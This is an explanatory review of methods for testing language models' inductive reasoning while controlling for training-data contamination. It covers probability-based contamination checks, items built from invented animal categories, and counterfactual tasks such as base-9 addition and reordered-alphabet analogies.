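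Schaeffer and colleagues also found that heavily contaminated models did much worse when they chose each token (a word or part of a word) more randomly, because one different token can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a long memorised solution. This effect is little help in checking for contamination on property induction tests, where the answer is usually a single choice.

### Using token probabilities

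When the training data is secret, the model's own probabilities can give a clue. A language model can assign a probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. Familiar texts tend to get high probabilities, but so do simple ones, so a high value alone proves little. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, get round this with a method called CoDeC, which compares the model with itself:

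1. Take one item from the test set and record the average log-probability of its tokens. This is 0 if the model is certain of every token and becomes more negative as the text becomes less expected.
2. Put another item from the same set in front of it, chosen at random, and record the average for the original item again.
3. Subtract the first average from the second.
4. Do this for every item. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which the difference is negative, meaning that the extra item made the text harder to predict.

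Suppose an item averages −2.0 alone and −1.7 after another item. This rise of 0.3 is normal for unfamiliar material, because the model can pick up style and vocabulary from the other item. Suppose a second item averages −1.1 alone and −1.3 after another, a fall of 0.2. The score is the percentage of items whose average falls, so if 35 out of 100 do, the score is 35%.

The method assumes that a model trained on the test set has already learned its style, so an extra item adds little and may disrupt a memorised sequence. Zawalski and colleagues tried CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. A dataset from the training data scored higher than an unseen one in 99.9% of comparisons. They treat scores above 80% as a strong warning of contamination, and scores below 60% alone as no evidence of it. Because some unseen datasets score higher than others, they recommend comparing several models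 on the same dataset, including one too old to have been trained on it.

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, made such a comparison before training models on several public datasets. The table shows some of their scores, in percent. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems, and Pythia is the older model.

| Dataset | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen3-4B | Falcon3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
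| MATH | 14.9 | 45.9 | 70.8 |
| GSM8K | 1.3 | 28.2 | 78.1 |
| GSM8K+ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen3's score of 28.2% on GSM8K would not be suspicious on its own, but it is about twenty times Pythia's.

The last row, GSM8K+, is harder to interpret. In this version, the researchers kept each word problem but gave new meanings to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so that a remembered answer would be wrong. Although there were strong signs that Falcon3 had been trained on the word problems, its score fell to zero. This is probably because the new definitions are worded similarly in every item, so seeing one item makes the next much easier to predict. Zawalski and colleagues warn that added labels and other format changes lower the score even for training data. The zeros are therefore poor evidence that the models had not been trained on the word problems.

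Property-induction items are an even worse fit for the method. Zawalski and colleagues found that a dataset of nearly identical items gets a low score whether or not the model has seen it, and the items Han and colleagues generated from templates are almost that similar. CoDeC also ignores the first ten tokens of each text, which would be most of an item as short as "Robins have property P, therefore all birds have property P."

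A tester could instead split the 1990 paper and later reviews into passages, run CoDeC on them, and compare the results with those for psychology articles published after the model was trained. This would test whether the model knows the literature, which is the more important question.

Model size also makes the results harder to interpret. Zawalski and colleagues found that a model with 253 billion parameters scored below 20% on every benchmark, while a much smaller model from the same family scored high on several. They take this as a sign that larger models rely less on memory, but it could also mean that the method is worse at detecting what larger models remember.

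### Removing parts of the question

In the fourth check, the tester removes information needed for the answer to find out what the model uses, rather than what it has read. If the model still gives the expected answer, it must be getting it from another source.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) did this with models trained to predict participants' choices in psychology experiments. The training data, Psych-101, records 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Critics had suspected that such models make little use of the task information and mainly extrapolate from each participant's earlier choices. Studies covering four experiments each had found some support for this view.

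Oh and Gobet removed parts of the record in stages, using eight models and 27 experiments. In one stage, they replaced the details of what participants saw and were told with vague phrases, such as "a shape" for "a small white triangle". They measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained:

R = (ln k − error with the reduced record) / (ln k − error with the full record)

Here k is the number of options, and the error is the average negative log of the probability that the model gave to the participant's choice. A model that guesses has an error of ln k, which is 0.693 for two options. If a model's error is 0.493 with the full record and 0.525 without the instructions, its advantage over guessing falls from 0.200 to 0.168, so R is 0.168/0.200, or 0.84.

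| What the model received | Average R |
|---|---|
| The full record | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Vague phrases in place of stimuli and feedback, with minimal instructions | −0.12 |
| Earlier choices only, with minimal instructions | −0.26 |

A negative value means that the model did worse than guessing. The models clearly depended on the content of the experiments, and earlier choices alone were not enough. Removing the instructions had little effect on performance, probably because the models could work out the task from the trials. A tester who removes one part of a question therefore has to make sure that the model cannot infer it from the rest.

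In the island question, the tester could leave out the sentence about which animals are alike. There would then be no reason to choose the enzyme in dorvels and traskets over the one in dorvels and mippens. If a model still chose the enzyme in dorvels and traskets, whichever order the two were listed in, its choice would probably come from memory of the item or from something irrelevant in the wording.

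However, a model that applies the published diversity finding would also pass this check. It needs to know which animals are alike to tell which evidence is more varied, so without that information it would have to guess, as would a model that worked out the answer itself.

### Combining checks on MMLU

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) applied three checks to six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to see whether they had already seen MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. They concluded that contamination is pervasive, but their results show how much such a conclusion depends on the method.

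One study searched the web for 513 questions and counted a question as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top search results along with the correct answer. It found that 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. The study also estimated that contamination adds about 4 percentage points to accuracy. It did not measure this effect, but calculated it by multiplying the reported accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4.

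GPT-4o then rewrote 100 questions, once in different words and once with key names replaced by descriptions. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the reworded questions and 54.5% on those with descriptions. The paper's breakdown by subject gives a different average for the originals, 66.0%, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Some of the drop may also come from the rewriting itself, since replacing a name with a description adds a step to the problem and an automatic rewrite can make a question vaguer. GPT-4o itself scored about 9 points higher on the reworded questions than on the originals.

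Finally, the researchers hid part of each question and asked the model to fill it in. In one version, they told the model the correct answer and hid the text of a wrong option. In the other, they hid the longest word in the question. On average, 72.5% of questions met their standard for contamination in at least one of these tests.

That figure is almost certainly too high, because it is based on the assumption that a model with no memory of the questions would almost never succeed. A model can often guess a missing word from context, and wrong options often follow a pattern, such as a series of dates or a list of related diseases. A better baseline would be the models' success rate on the same test with new questions of the same kind, which they cannot have seen.

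DeepSeek-R1 supplied text resembling the missing option more often than any other model, but it never reproduced an option or a missing word exactly. Reddy and Karmakar infer that it had stored the questions' general content without their wording. But it answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, when guessing among four options would give 25%. For such a capable model, a fault in how the researchers extracted its answers seems a more likely explanation.

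The missing-word test would work better on some classic induction items than on MMLU. If a tester shows a model "Hippos and ___ have property P, therefore all mammals have property P", dozens of animals would fit. A model that repeatedly fills the gap with "hamsters" has probably been trained on the published example. As with MMLU, the tester should also give the model newly written arguments, in case it tends to answer "hamsters" whatever the argument.

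### Negative results on closed models

A positive result from one of these checks can be informative, but a negative result is much less informative for a closed model, whose developer does not publish the training data. The tester cannot search that data, and a web search covers only what is online and indexed at the time. CoDeC is also hard to run on many commercial services because they do not return probabilities for text that the user supplies. Zawalski and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from repeated answers, but this is noisier.

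The recognition check is still possible, but its results depend on how readily a model names studies. Gemini 3.1 Pro named almost six times as many studies as Claude Opus 4.7, but it seems unlikely to have read six times as many of the papers. Gemini may have been more likely to offer a title when unsure.

Checks on open models may also understate how much test material closed models have seen. Spiesberger and colleagues expect more semantic duplicates in the training data of leading commercial models, because those datasets are much larger and developers now deliberately generate reworded versions of existing texts. Items that testers type into a consumer chatbot during a pilot may also end up in later training data.

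A negative result on a recognition check can be weak evidence that a model hasn't learned a finding. Suppose the tester thinks there is an 80% chance that the model has learned it, and the check detects that knowledge one time in five and never gives a false alarm. If the check finds nothing, the probability falls only to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.20), or about 76%. Repeating the same check would not help much if the model failed to report the finding for the same reason each time.

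### How new an item has to be

If testers cannot establish what a model has read, they can instead write items that knowing the classic experiments would not help it answer. People disagree about how different these items need to be from the classic ones.

On the strict view, a minor variation of an item the model has seen is still contamination, because Spiesberger and colleagues define semantic duplicates so that an item can be a copy even if its wording and subject matter differ. The gains on unseen MuSR puzzles support this view. Spiesberger and colleagues call such gains shallow generalization when they do not extend to other tests of the same ability. On the strict view, all 792 template-based pairs in Han and colleagues' study are doubtful.

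The usual reply is that people also reason by reworking what they have learned. Participants in the 1990 study had spent their lives learning about animals and drawing conclusions from examples. If using familiar patterns disqualified an answer, theirs would not count as reasoning either. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, argue similarly that learning from statistical patterns can lead to forming abstract ideas. Zawalski and colleagues compare a contaminated model to a contestant who prepares for the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving every past problem. The contestant learns real mathematics, but also habits that help only in that competition, such as expecting every assumption in a problem to be necessary.

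Prior learning does not rule out reasoning, but it still causes a problem for tests of property induction. Psychologists would not normally want participants who had just attended a lecture on the diversity effect. Those participants could still reason well, but their answers would no longer show whether they would have found varied evidence more convincing without being told that people do. Most language models have probably read about the effect, so their answers have the same limitation.

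So how new an item must be depends on what the tester wants to learn. The table shows four ways to change the diversity item, each of which means the model can rely less on memory.

| What is new | Example | What the model could still recall |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "A vet finds the same enzyme in hippos and hamsters" | The answer to the original item |
| Categories | Dorvels, mippens, traskets and lonfers | The finding that varied evidence is stronger |
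| Combination of evidence | A larger island, where three similar animals compete with two dissimilar ones | Separate findings about number and variety, but not how to weigh them |
| Expected answer | A case in which the usual finding points to the wrong choice | General experience of judging evidence |

If the tester only wants to predict how a model will answer everyday questions, new wording may be enough, because users also ask familiar questions in new words. More broadly, Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not need models that cope with unfamiliar problems if training can cover all the common ones. But they argue that developers should then say openly that they are relying on coverage, and that wide coverage may still not work as well in practice as real generalization. For a tester who wants to know whether a model can work out what evidence supports, only the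 last two rows of the table offer much protection.

Zimmerman and colleagues tried to make the correct answer unlike ordinary text. They described the rules of invented languages in plain English, choosing features that are rare or unknown in real languages, and gave no examples of correct output. A model that merely continued with common word sequences would break the rules. They tested GPT-4o, Llama, OLMo, and Qwen with and without written reasoning, collecting 50 responses from each for every rule. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and most models followed most of them. Some responses to difficult translation tasks matched the answer key exactly.

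This is good evidence against the claim that language models only repeat common word patterns, and Zimmerman and colleagues conclude no more than that. They accept that "pattern matching" could describe everything the models did if the term covers patterns at any level of abstraction. Although the languages were new, following written instructions was a familiar task, and at least some of the models had been trained extensively on it. The tasks were also deductive, in that the rules determined which answers were correct. The instructions in an inductive test must leave the answer open, so the tester needs another way to prevent the model from answering with a generalization it remembers.

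## Building items from invented categories and properties

If the animals and the property in a question are both invented, a model has no facts about them to recall. The relation between the categories, which produces effects such as diversity, can stay the same. To build such an item, a tester chooses a phenomenon and the relation behind it, makes up names, teaches the categories in the prompt, checks that the model has learned them, and asks about a new property. A model that knows the published finding can still apply it, but the tester can change the relation between the categories, keep everything else the same, and see whether the answer changes.

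### Half-invented items

Most earlier studies invented either the property or the category, but not both. In 2021, *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* paired made-up properties such as "can dax" with 565 members of ten real categories, including birds, tools and fruit. This produced 12,180 pairs of premises and conclusions, such as "Robins can dax" and "All birds can dax". The study measured the probability that GPT-2, BERT and other models of the time assigned to each conclusion, given its premise. A model sensitive to typicality should assign "All birds can dax" a higher probability after a sentence about robins than after one about penguins.

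A model may also assign the conclusion a high probability just because it repeats "can dax". The researchers estimated this tendency with conclusions about an unrelated category, such as fruit after a premise about birds. They also shuffled the words of the premise to see how much the model relied on individual words. Together, these two effects explained 43% of the variation in the scores. After the researchers adjusted for them, the scores correlated modestly with human typicality ratings (0.27 to 0.45). The models are long obsolete, but repetition can still inflate any score based on a conclusion's probability.

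In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) asked four small open models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" Half of the 4,032 pairs matched a category with one of its members, and the rest matched it with a non-member that was either similar (birds and bees) or dissimilar (birds and cabinets). The models answered correctly for 79% to 90% of the pairs. They also usually said no when the property changed between premise and conclusion, so they were not answering yes to everything.

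If all birds are daxable, then robins and penguins are equally certain to be daxable. Yet the models that Rodriguez and colleagues studied were, like people, more confident about members that resembled the category as a whole. When the researchers looked inside the models, they could not fully separate how the models processed category membership from how they processed similarity. Real animals pose this difficulty in general, because their names evoke whatever the model has learned about how similar they are, which the tester can only estimate. If the animals are invented, the tester decides how similar they are.

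*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) pairs invented animals with real properties. A typical item reads "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." A model passes if it gives the ending a higher probability when the wug is a robin than when it is a penguin. The 22 models tested averaged 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Average accuracy fell to 59% when a sentence about a second invented animal, such as "A dax is a penguin", came before the first sentence, and to 47% when it came just before the conclusion. Current models are far stronger, but a test with several invented animals still has to rule out errors from mixing them up.

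### Choosing the relation

A diversity item needs a category with at least two dissimilar groups and two sets of evidence that share one animal. The second animal comes from the same group as the shared animal in one set and from a different group in the other. The conclusion has to cover the whole category.

The four island animals suit this design. None is more typical than the others, so the tester does not have to select pairs as carefully as Han and colleagues did with real animals. An item that tests typicality would need a different island, where one animal resembles the rest more closely than any other animal does.

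### Making and screening the names

Invented names should look like ordinary words but mean nothing. The program Wuggy generates pronounceable non-words by imitating the structure of real English words. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) built their own generator, which learned which letters tend to follow one another at the beginning, middle and end of words. They then filtered out real English words, repeated characters and unpronounceable strings of consonants.

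A name can pass such filters and still suggest a meaning. Sadhu and colleagues describe their names as semantically empty, but one of the names, "Atool", is their example of a type of tool. For *Latent Taxonomies*, Wuggy produced "cokol", which is close to *sokol*, the Czech word for falcon.

*Words that make SENSE* (2026) used a stricter rule. It dropped any invented word that was one letter away from a dictionary entry, shared a stem with one or sounded like one. Lonfer would fail, because changing or removing one letter gives "longer", "confer" or "loner". The name is good enough for an illustration, but a real test would need another.

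Well-known invented words are also a risk. Psychologists have used "wug" since 1958, and pictures usually show it as a bird. Misra and colleagues therefore repeated COMPS with new names such as "kifosa" and "lepuvu". The general pattern of results held. Models made the same choice as before on 93% of items with one invented animal, but on only about 73% of items with two. Many of these models were close to guessing on the harder items, so we would expect some choices to change with any new names. Still, a tester using four invented animals should try many sets of names.

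Names can also differ in how a model splits them into tokens. An invented word usually becomes several fragments, and *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) describes these as the main clue to meaning that a model gets from the word's form. The fragments can carry meaning, since real words that share a token tend to be closer in meaning than words that only share a string of the same length. Depending on the model, "trasket" might share a token with "basket".

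To limit this, a tester can run candidate names through each model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and keep names that have similar numbers of tokens and share none. In *Latent Taxonomies*, every animal-like name took two or three tokens, and no two names ended in the same token. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) instead made words by joining short tokens chosen at random from each model's own vocabulary. This gives more control over the tokens, but different models see different words, and some words may be awkward for human participants to read.

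Uneven splitting distorts results most when the score is the probability of the invented word itself, because a word's later fragments can be easy to predict from its first. It matters less when the model answers with a short label, as in the item below.

The tester should search for each name on the web and in open collections of training data. Some will turn out to be surnames, brands or words in other languages. Publishing the items also puts their names online, so a generator of new names is more useful than a fixed list.

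### A complete diversity item

The tester could simply state that dorvels and mippens are alike, but then the model would not have to judge their similarity. Listing the animals' properties leaves that judgment to the model:

> Four kinds of animal live on an island. Dorvels have short tails, green eyes and red coats. They sleep in burrows and whistle when alarmed. Mippens have short tails, yellow eyes and red coats. They sleep in burrows and whistle when alarmed. Traskets have short tails, brown eyes and white coats. They sleep in reeds and click when alarmed. Lonfers have short tails, blue eyes and white coats. They sleep in reeds and click when alarmed. A biologist has found enzyme J3 in dorvels and mippens, and enzyme R7 in dorvels and traskets. For each enzyme, she has tested only those two kinds of animal. Which enzyme is more likely to occur in all four kinds?

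The expected answer is R7. Each animal has five listed properties. Members of a pair share four of them, and animals from different pairs share only the short tail. If similarity is the proportion of properties that two animals share, it is 0.8 within a pair and 0.2 between pairs, as in the earlier calculations. Coverage is therefore 0.90 for the dorvel and the trasket, and 0.60 for the dorvel and the mippen.

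Two details of the wording rule out other ways of reaching an answer. The item says that the biologist has tested only two kinds for each enzyme, because otherwise a model might infer that she looked for the enzyme in the others and did not find it. The descriptions also leave out diet. If dorvels and mippens both ate bark, J3 might be an enzyme for digesting bark, and a model could reject J3 for that reason without considering how varied the evidence was.

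The matched canonical version uses the same question but needs no descriptions, because the model already knows the animals:

> A biologist has found enzyme J3 in hippos and rhinos, and enzyme R7 in hippos and hamsters. For each enzyme, she has tested only those two kinds of animal. Which enzyme is more likely to occur in all mammals?

In the control, the properties that marked out the pairs are gone. The second paragraph of the invented item stays the same, and the first becomes:

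> Four kinds of animal live on an island. Dorvels have short tails, green eyes and red coats. They sleep in burrows and whistle when alarmed. Mippens have short tails, yellow eyes and grey coats. They sleep in treetops and growl when alarmed. Traskets have short tails, brown eyes and white coats. They sleep in reeds and click when alarmed. Lonfers have short tails, blue eyes and black coats. They sleep in caves and hiss when alarmed.

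Now any two animals share only the short tail. Coverage is 0.60 for both sets of evidence, so the evidence supports both enzymes equally. *Latent Taxonomies* included a similar control for models trained on an invented taxonomy. Without shared properties, the models no longer favoured animals from the same category.

The new words in the control can create accidental similarities, since caves, for example, are rather like burrows. The tester can shuffle the properties among the animals from one version to the next, or use a second control that needs no new words. In that control, dorvels share a coat colour with mippens, a sleeping place with traskets and an alarm call with lonfers. For each of these properties, the remaining two animals share the other value. Any two animals then have exactly two of the five properties in common, and coverage is 0.70 for both sets of evidence.

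The three versions are most informative together:

| Canonical | Invented | Control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R7 | R7 | No preference | The model uses the shared properties |
| R7 | No preference | No preference | The model relies on familiar animals, or has not learned the new ones |
| R7 | R7 | R7 | Something in the wording or format favours R7 |

A tester can detect "no preference" only across many versions of an item. There are 24 ways to give the four names to the four roles, two orders for the biologist's findings and two ways to assign the enzyme labels, so there are 96 versions in all. For the canonical item, the tester would vary only the order and the labels. A model that always chose the first enzyme, or always J3, would be right in exactly half the versions. In the table, "R7" means whichever enzyme has the more varied evidence.

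### Checking that the model has learned the categories

If a model chooses the wrong enzyme, it may have misjudged the evidence or lost track of the animals. The tester can distinguish these by giving the model the same descriptions and asking which animal is most like a lonfer. A slightly harder check is to say that lonfers have a third enzyme and ask whether traskets or mippens are more likely to have it. If the model fails this similarity question, it has not learned enough about the animals for its answer about diversity to be very informative.

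These checks belong in separate conversations, because a question about similarity draws attention to the pairs. Question order had large effects in DERELAB, where models answered one question about whether a conclusion still held and another about whether new evidence had weakened it. Gemma-4-31B detected weakening evidence 97% of the time when the question about weakening came second, but only 26% when it came first.

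Correct answers need checking as well, because a model can give one without knowing the underlying fact. In COMPS, when models got the fact wrong, they still gave the right answer to the matching item with one invented animal 41% of the time. For example, a model might rate "A penguin can fly" as more probable than "A robin can fly", yet correctly rate "A wug can fly" as more probable when told that a wug is a robin than when told it is a penguin. With only two choices, guessing would produce many such cases, so the figure doesn't prove that models used a shortcut.

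### Tests with wholly invented categories

Some recent tests invent all the categories, though they study other kinds of reasoning. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) generated fictional category trees with parts missing and asked models for hypotheses that would explain a set of observations. Models were highly accurate when the tree was shallow and one hypothesis was enough. The test also scored the quality of each hypothesis, including how well it followed Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations.

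DERELAB tests reasoning about conclusions that new information can overturn. Each conversation begins with a hierarchy of invented things, a statement that the top category has some property, and a question about whether a particular member has it. Later sentences add exceptions, some of which apply to a different branch and should not change the answer. The main test has 900 conversations and 18,390 questions. GPT-5.1 answered 97% of the questions correctly for small branching hierarchies and 80% for large ones.

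Sadhu and colleagues tested whether the scores depended on the particular items by giving eight models 20 newly generated sets of the easier conversations. No model's scores differed significantly between sets. A tester can therefore replace the items regularly and still compare results, at least when the generator keeps the difficulty constant.

Neither test measures whether varied evidence is more convincing. DERELAB also has a formal rule that determines every answer, so it is closer to deduction than the island item is.

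### What invented items leave out

Invented items remove much of the knowledge that people use in real inductive problems. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the relevant kind of similarity depends on the property. Bears and whales are likely to share a feature of their arteries because both are mammals, while tigers and eagles might both study their food before attacking. A word like "daxable" doesn't indicate which kind of similarity matters. A model that handles "daxable" well might therefore still be poor at choosing the relevant similarity, which is a large part of everyday induction.

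A tester can restore some of this knowledge without using real facts. Half of the invented properties in *Bears, all bears, and some bears* sound real, such as having "the T9 hormone". A model can infer from a name like this, or like "enzyme J3", that biological similarity is relevant. The tester can put any other knowledge the item needs in the prompt, where every model and human participant will see it.

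The loss also has a benefit, because with invented categories the tester knows exactly what information everyone has received. Experiments with people can use an unfamiliar property but usually need familiar categories, and nobody can measure how much each participant already knows about dogs or birds. Results from invented categories need a new human comparison, because the participants in the 1990 study were judging familiar animals.

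### Induction or lookup

Putting all the relevant facts in the prompt may make the task too easy. A short program could count the properties each pair of animals shares, choose the enzyme found in the less similar pair, and get every version of the island item right. That would still be an inductive inference in one sense, since the prompt doesn't specify which enzyme all four animals have. The similarity-coverage formula is a similar calculation, and it predicts people's judgments fairly well. But evidence about real animals is rarely a tidy list of five properties, so success on the item may not carry over to messier evidence. The tester can make counting harder by spreading the facts through a longer text, adding irrelevant ones, or having animals from different pairs share some properties.

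A prompt can also reveal the answer through the position of words. Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, gave 12 models up to six solved COMPS items before each test item. The right answer was always the first animal mentioned in one set of examples and always the second in another. When the models had to complete a sentence, the examples raised their accuracy to about the level they had for real animals. When the researchers reworded the task as a question ("Which one of them has a flat tail?"), many models chose the animal in the same position as the answers in the examples, and some did worse than guessing when the right answer was in the other position. Models trained to follow instructions did better, but one still favoured the first animal whatever the examples showed. Solved examples in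 an island test should therefore vary the position of the answer and use different names from the test items.

### Difficulty caused by strange words

A model might do worse on invented items because unusual strings are hard to process or remember, not because it reasons badly. *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 open models on statements such as "Even though I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer feps to geks", which implies that feps are leafy vegetables. The models did significantly better when real names replaced the invented ones. The invented names might have been harder to process or remember, but a model that knows which real things are leafy vegetables can also answer without following the sentence.

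Some of the extra difficulty probably comes from keeping track of many new facts, and written reasoning can help with that. In DERELAB's larger branching hierarchies, when given irrelevant new information, Qwen3-32B answered correctly 68% of the time without extended reasoning and 94% with it. A test that allows only one-word answers may therefore measure how well a model keeps track of facts in the prompt as much as how well it judges evidence.

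To measure the effect of the names separately, the tester can add a version modelled on COMPS, telling the model that a dorvel is a kind of hippo, a mippen a kind of rhino and a trasket a kind of hamster, and then asking about all mammals. The names are as strange as before, but the categories are familiar. If a model chooses R7 here but not in the fully invented item, strange names alone are unlikely to have caused its failure on the invented item. If it fails both but passes the canonical version, the names are a likely cause, and the tester will have to correct for them when scoring.

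## Changing the rules of familiar puzzles

A model that remembers the published finding can still answer a diversity question correctly when the animals in it are invented. With some other puzzles, the tester can go further by keeping the puzzle's form but changing one of its conventions, such as the order of the alphabet, so that the answer a model would give from memory becomes wrong. Researchers call this a counterfactual task.

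### Adding in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), a different team from CogGym's, set out the general method and tried it on 11 tasks. The simplest was adding two-digit numbers. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so "10" means nine, and 27 + 62 is 100. The 7 and the 2 make nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. The 2, the 6 and the carried 1 also make nine, so the solver writes 10 in front of the 0.

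Column addition works the same way in base 9 as in base 10, except that the solver carries at nine instead of ten. A model should do about equally well in both if it has learned the general procedure, but much worse in base 9 if it has mostly learned base-10 sums.

A model can also fail because it overlooked the new convention. To check for this, the researchers asked a much simpler question whose answer depends on the convention. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. The number after 18, for instance, is 20, but a model still working in base 10 would answer 19.

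The table shows GPT-4's accuracy, in percent, when it was prompted to think step by step. The last column gives its accuracy after 16 solved examples.

| Base | Next-number check | Addition | Addition after 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 90.0 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 91.0 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 passed the check at least 90% of the time in every base, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. Without examples, it did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are rare. If the changed sums had simply been harder, base 16 should have been among the worst, because it needs six extra digits. How often each base appeared in the training data therefore seems to matter.

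The solved examples cut the gap between base 10 and base 9 from about 60 points to about 12. GPT-4 could evidently do most of these sums, but not reliably when given only an instruction.

The other tasks included running programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and judging whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places. GPT-4's accuracy on the chess task fell from 88% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although it got every check question right. GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 also generally did worse on the changed tasks, but the models still did better than guessing on most of them. Wu, Qiu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on habits that worked only under the usual conditions.

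### One analogy in two alphabets

In base-9 addition, the solver is told the rule and only has to apply it. A letter-string analogy is closer to induction, because the solver has to infer the rule from an example. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles in 1985. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, having inferred that the last letter changes to the next one in the alphabet. But "replace the last letter with e" fits the example equally well and gives i j k e.

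To make the puzzle counterfactual, the tester puts a new alphabet in the prompt. Several studies have used this one:

> xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

The table shows the same kind of analogy in both alphabets. The last column gives the answer a solver would get by counting on from the last letter using the ordinary alphabet.

| Alphabet and step | Example | Question | Correct answer | Recited answer |
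|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one place | a b c d → a b c e | i j k l | i j k m | i j k m |
| Reordered, one place | q a h v → q a h g | k w b f | k w b z | k w b g |
| Reordered, two places | q a h v → q a h m | k w b f | k w b t | k w b h |

In the second row, g comes right after v in the new alphabet, so the last letter has again moved forward by one. The letter after f is now z, but a model that uses the standard alphabet will answer g.

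### The first results and two challenges

The dispute over these puzzles began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), which gave letter-string problems in the ordinary alphabet to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates. The problems used six kinds of change: extending a sequence, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, replacing the first letter with the one before it in the alphabet, removing a repeated letter, correcting a letter that was out of place, and sorting. Harder problems also altered the second string, for example by reversing or doubling its letters.

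GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students', so if students got 60% right, GPT-3 would get about 73%. It also beat 40 students on digit matrices, a new puzzle in which the solver fills the gap in a grid of numbers. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had learned to solve a broad range of analogy problems without direct training on them.

Hodel and West (2023), in their *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have trained on similar letter strings, a possibility Webb and colleagues had acknowledged during peer review. Hodel and West changed the problems by reordering the alphabet and increasing the step from one place to two. They gave 50 problems of each kind to GPT-3 and had 121 undergraduates solve 18 problems each. With both changes, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds, while the students did about as well as on the original problems. GPT-3 continued to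 do well only on sorting and on removing a repeated letter, where the answer uses only letters already in the question.

Their comprehension check was rather lenient. They counted GPT-3 as able to handle a change if it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy, so it could pass with a good deal of confusion about the new alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the size of the change by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet. They made seven alphabets for each number, plus two out of symbols. They kept the step at one place and tested 136 people recruited online. Over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people averaged 75%, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. The models' accuracy fell as the alphabet changed, most sharply with symbols, while people's accuracy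 stayed fairly level.

As a stricter check, this study asked GPT-4 to name the next or previous letter in a new alphabet. GPT-4 was correct at least 99% of the time for the next letter and at least 93% of the time for the previous one. It could therefore read the new order, but often failed to use it in an analogy.

Some of the changed problems were weaker tests than others. In one sample prompt, b and u had swapped places in the alphabet, and the question was what i j k l changes to. The answer is i j k m in either alphabet, so a model that ignored the new order would still be right. When only a few letters have moved, the tester needs to choose problems whose answers differ between the new alphabet and the usual one.

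### The reply about counting

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) suggested that the failures might reflect poor counting rather than poor analogical reasoning. To solve a problem in a reordered alphabet, a model has to work out each letter's position in the list, and language models of the time were bad at counting.

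To test this, the researchers used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. They did not tell it to use code, but on the problem in the table's third row, it wrote a short program to look up the letters' positions. It found that the last letter had moved from position 15 to position 17, and applied the same step to f.

With code, GPT-4 did about as well as people (p = 0.496 for the difference). This comparison used 60 problems at each step size; 99 people solved one-place problems and 97 others solved two-place problems. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people.

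The gap disappeared, but many of the errors remained. The counts in the supplement imply that GPT-4 with code solved 40 of the 60 one-place problems and 30 of the 60 two-place problems. It failed all 20 problems that involved correcting a letter. But 23 of its 50 errors followed a different rule that also fitted the example. In one sorting problem, x k l y w changes to x y l k w, and the question is what h r q a j changes to. Sorting by the new alphabet gives j r q a h, the expected answer. But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives h a q r j. In Lewis and Mitchell's sample of wrong human answers, 39% also followed an alternative rule.

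Webb and colleagues also considered contamination, because Hodel and West had published their problems before the training cutoff of this version of GPT-4. GPT-4 with code did about equally well with a second, new alphabet. Without code, an older version with an earlier cutoff scored about the same as the newer one. Memory of the published problems is therefore unlikely to explain the success.

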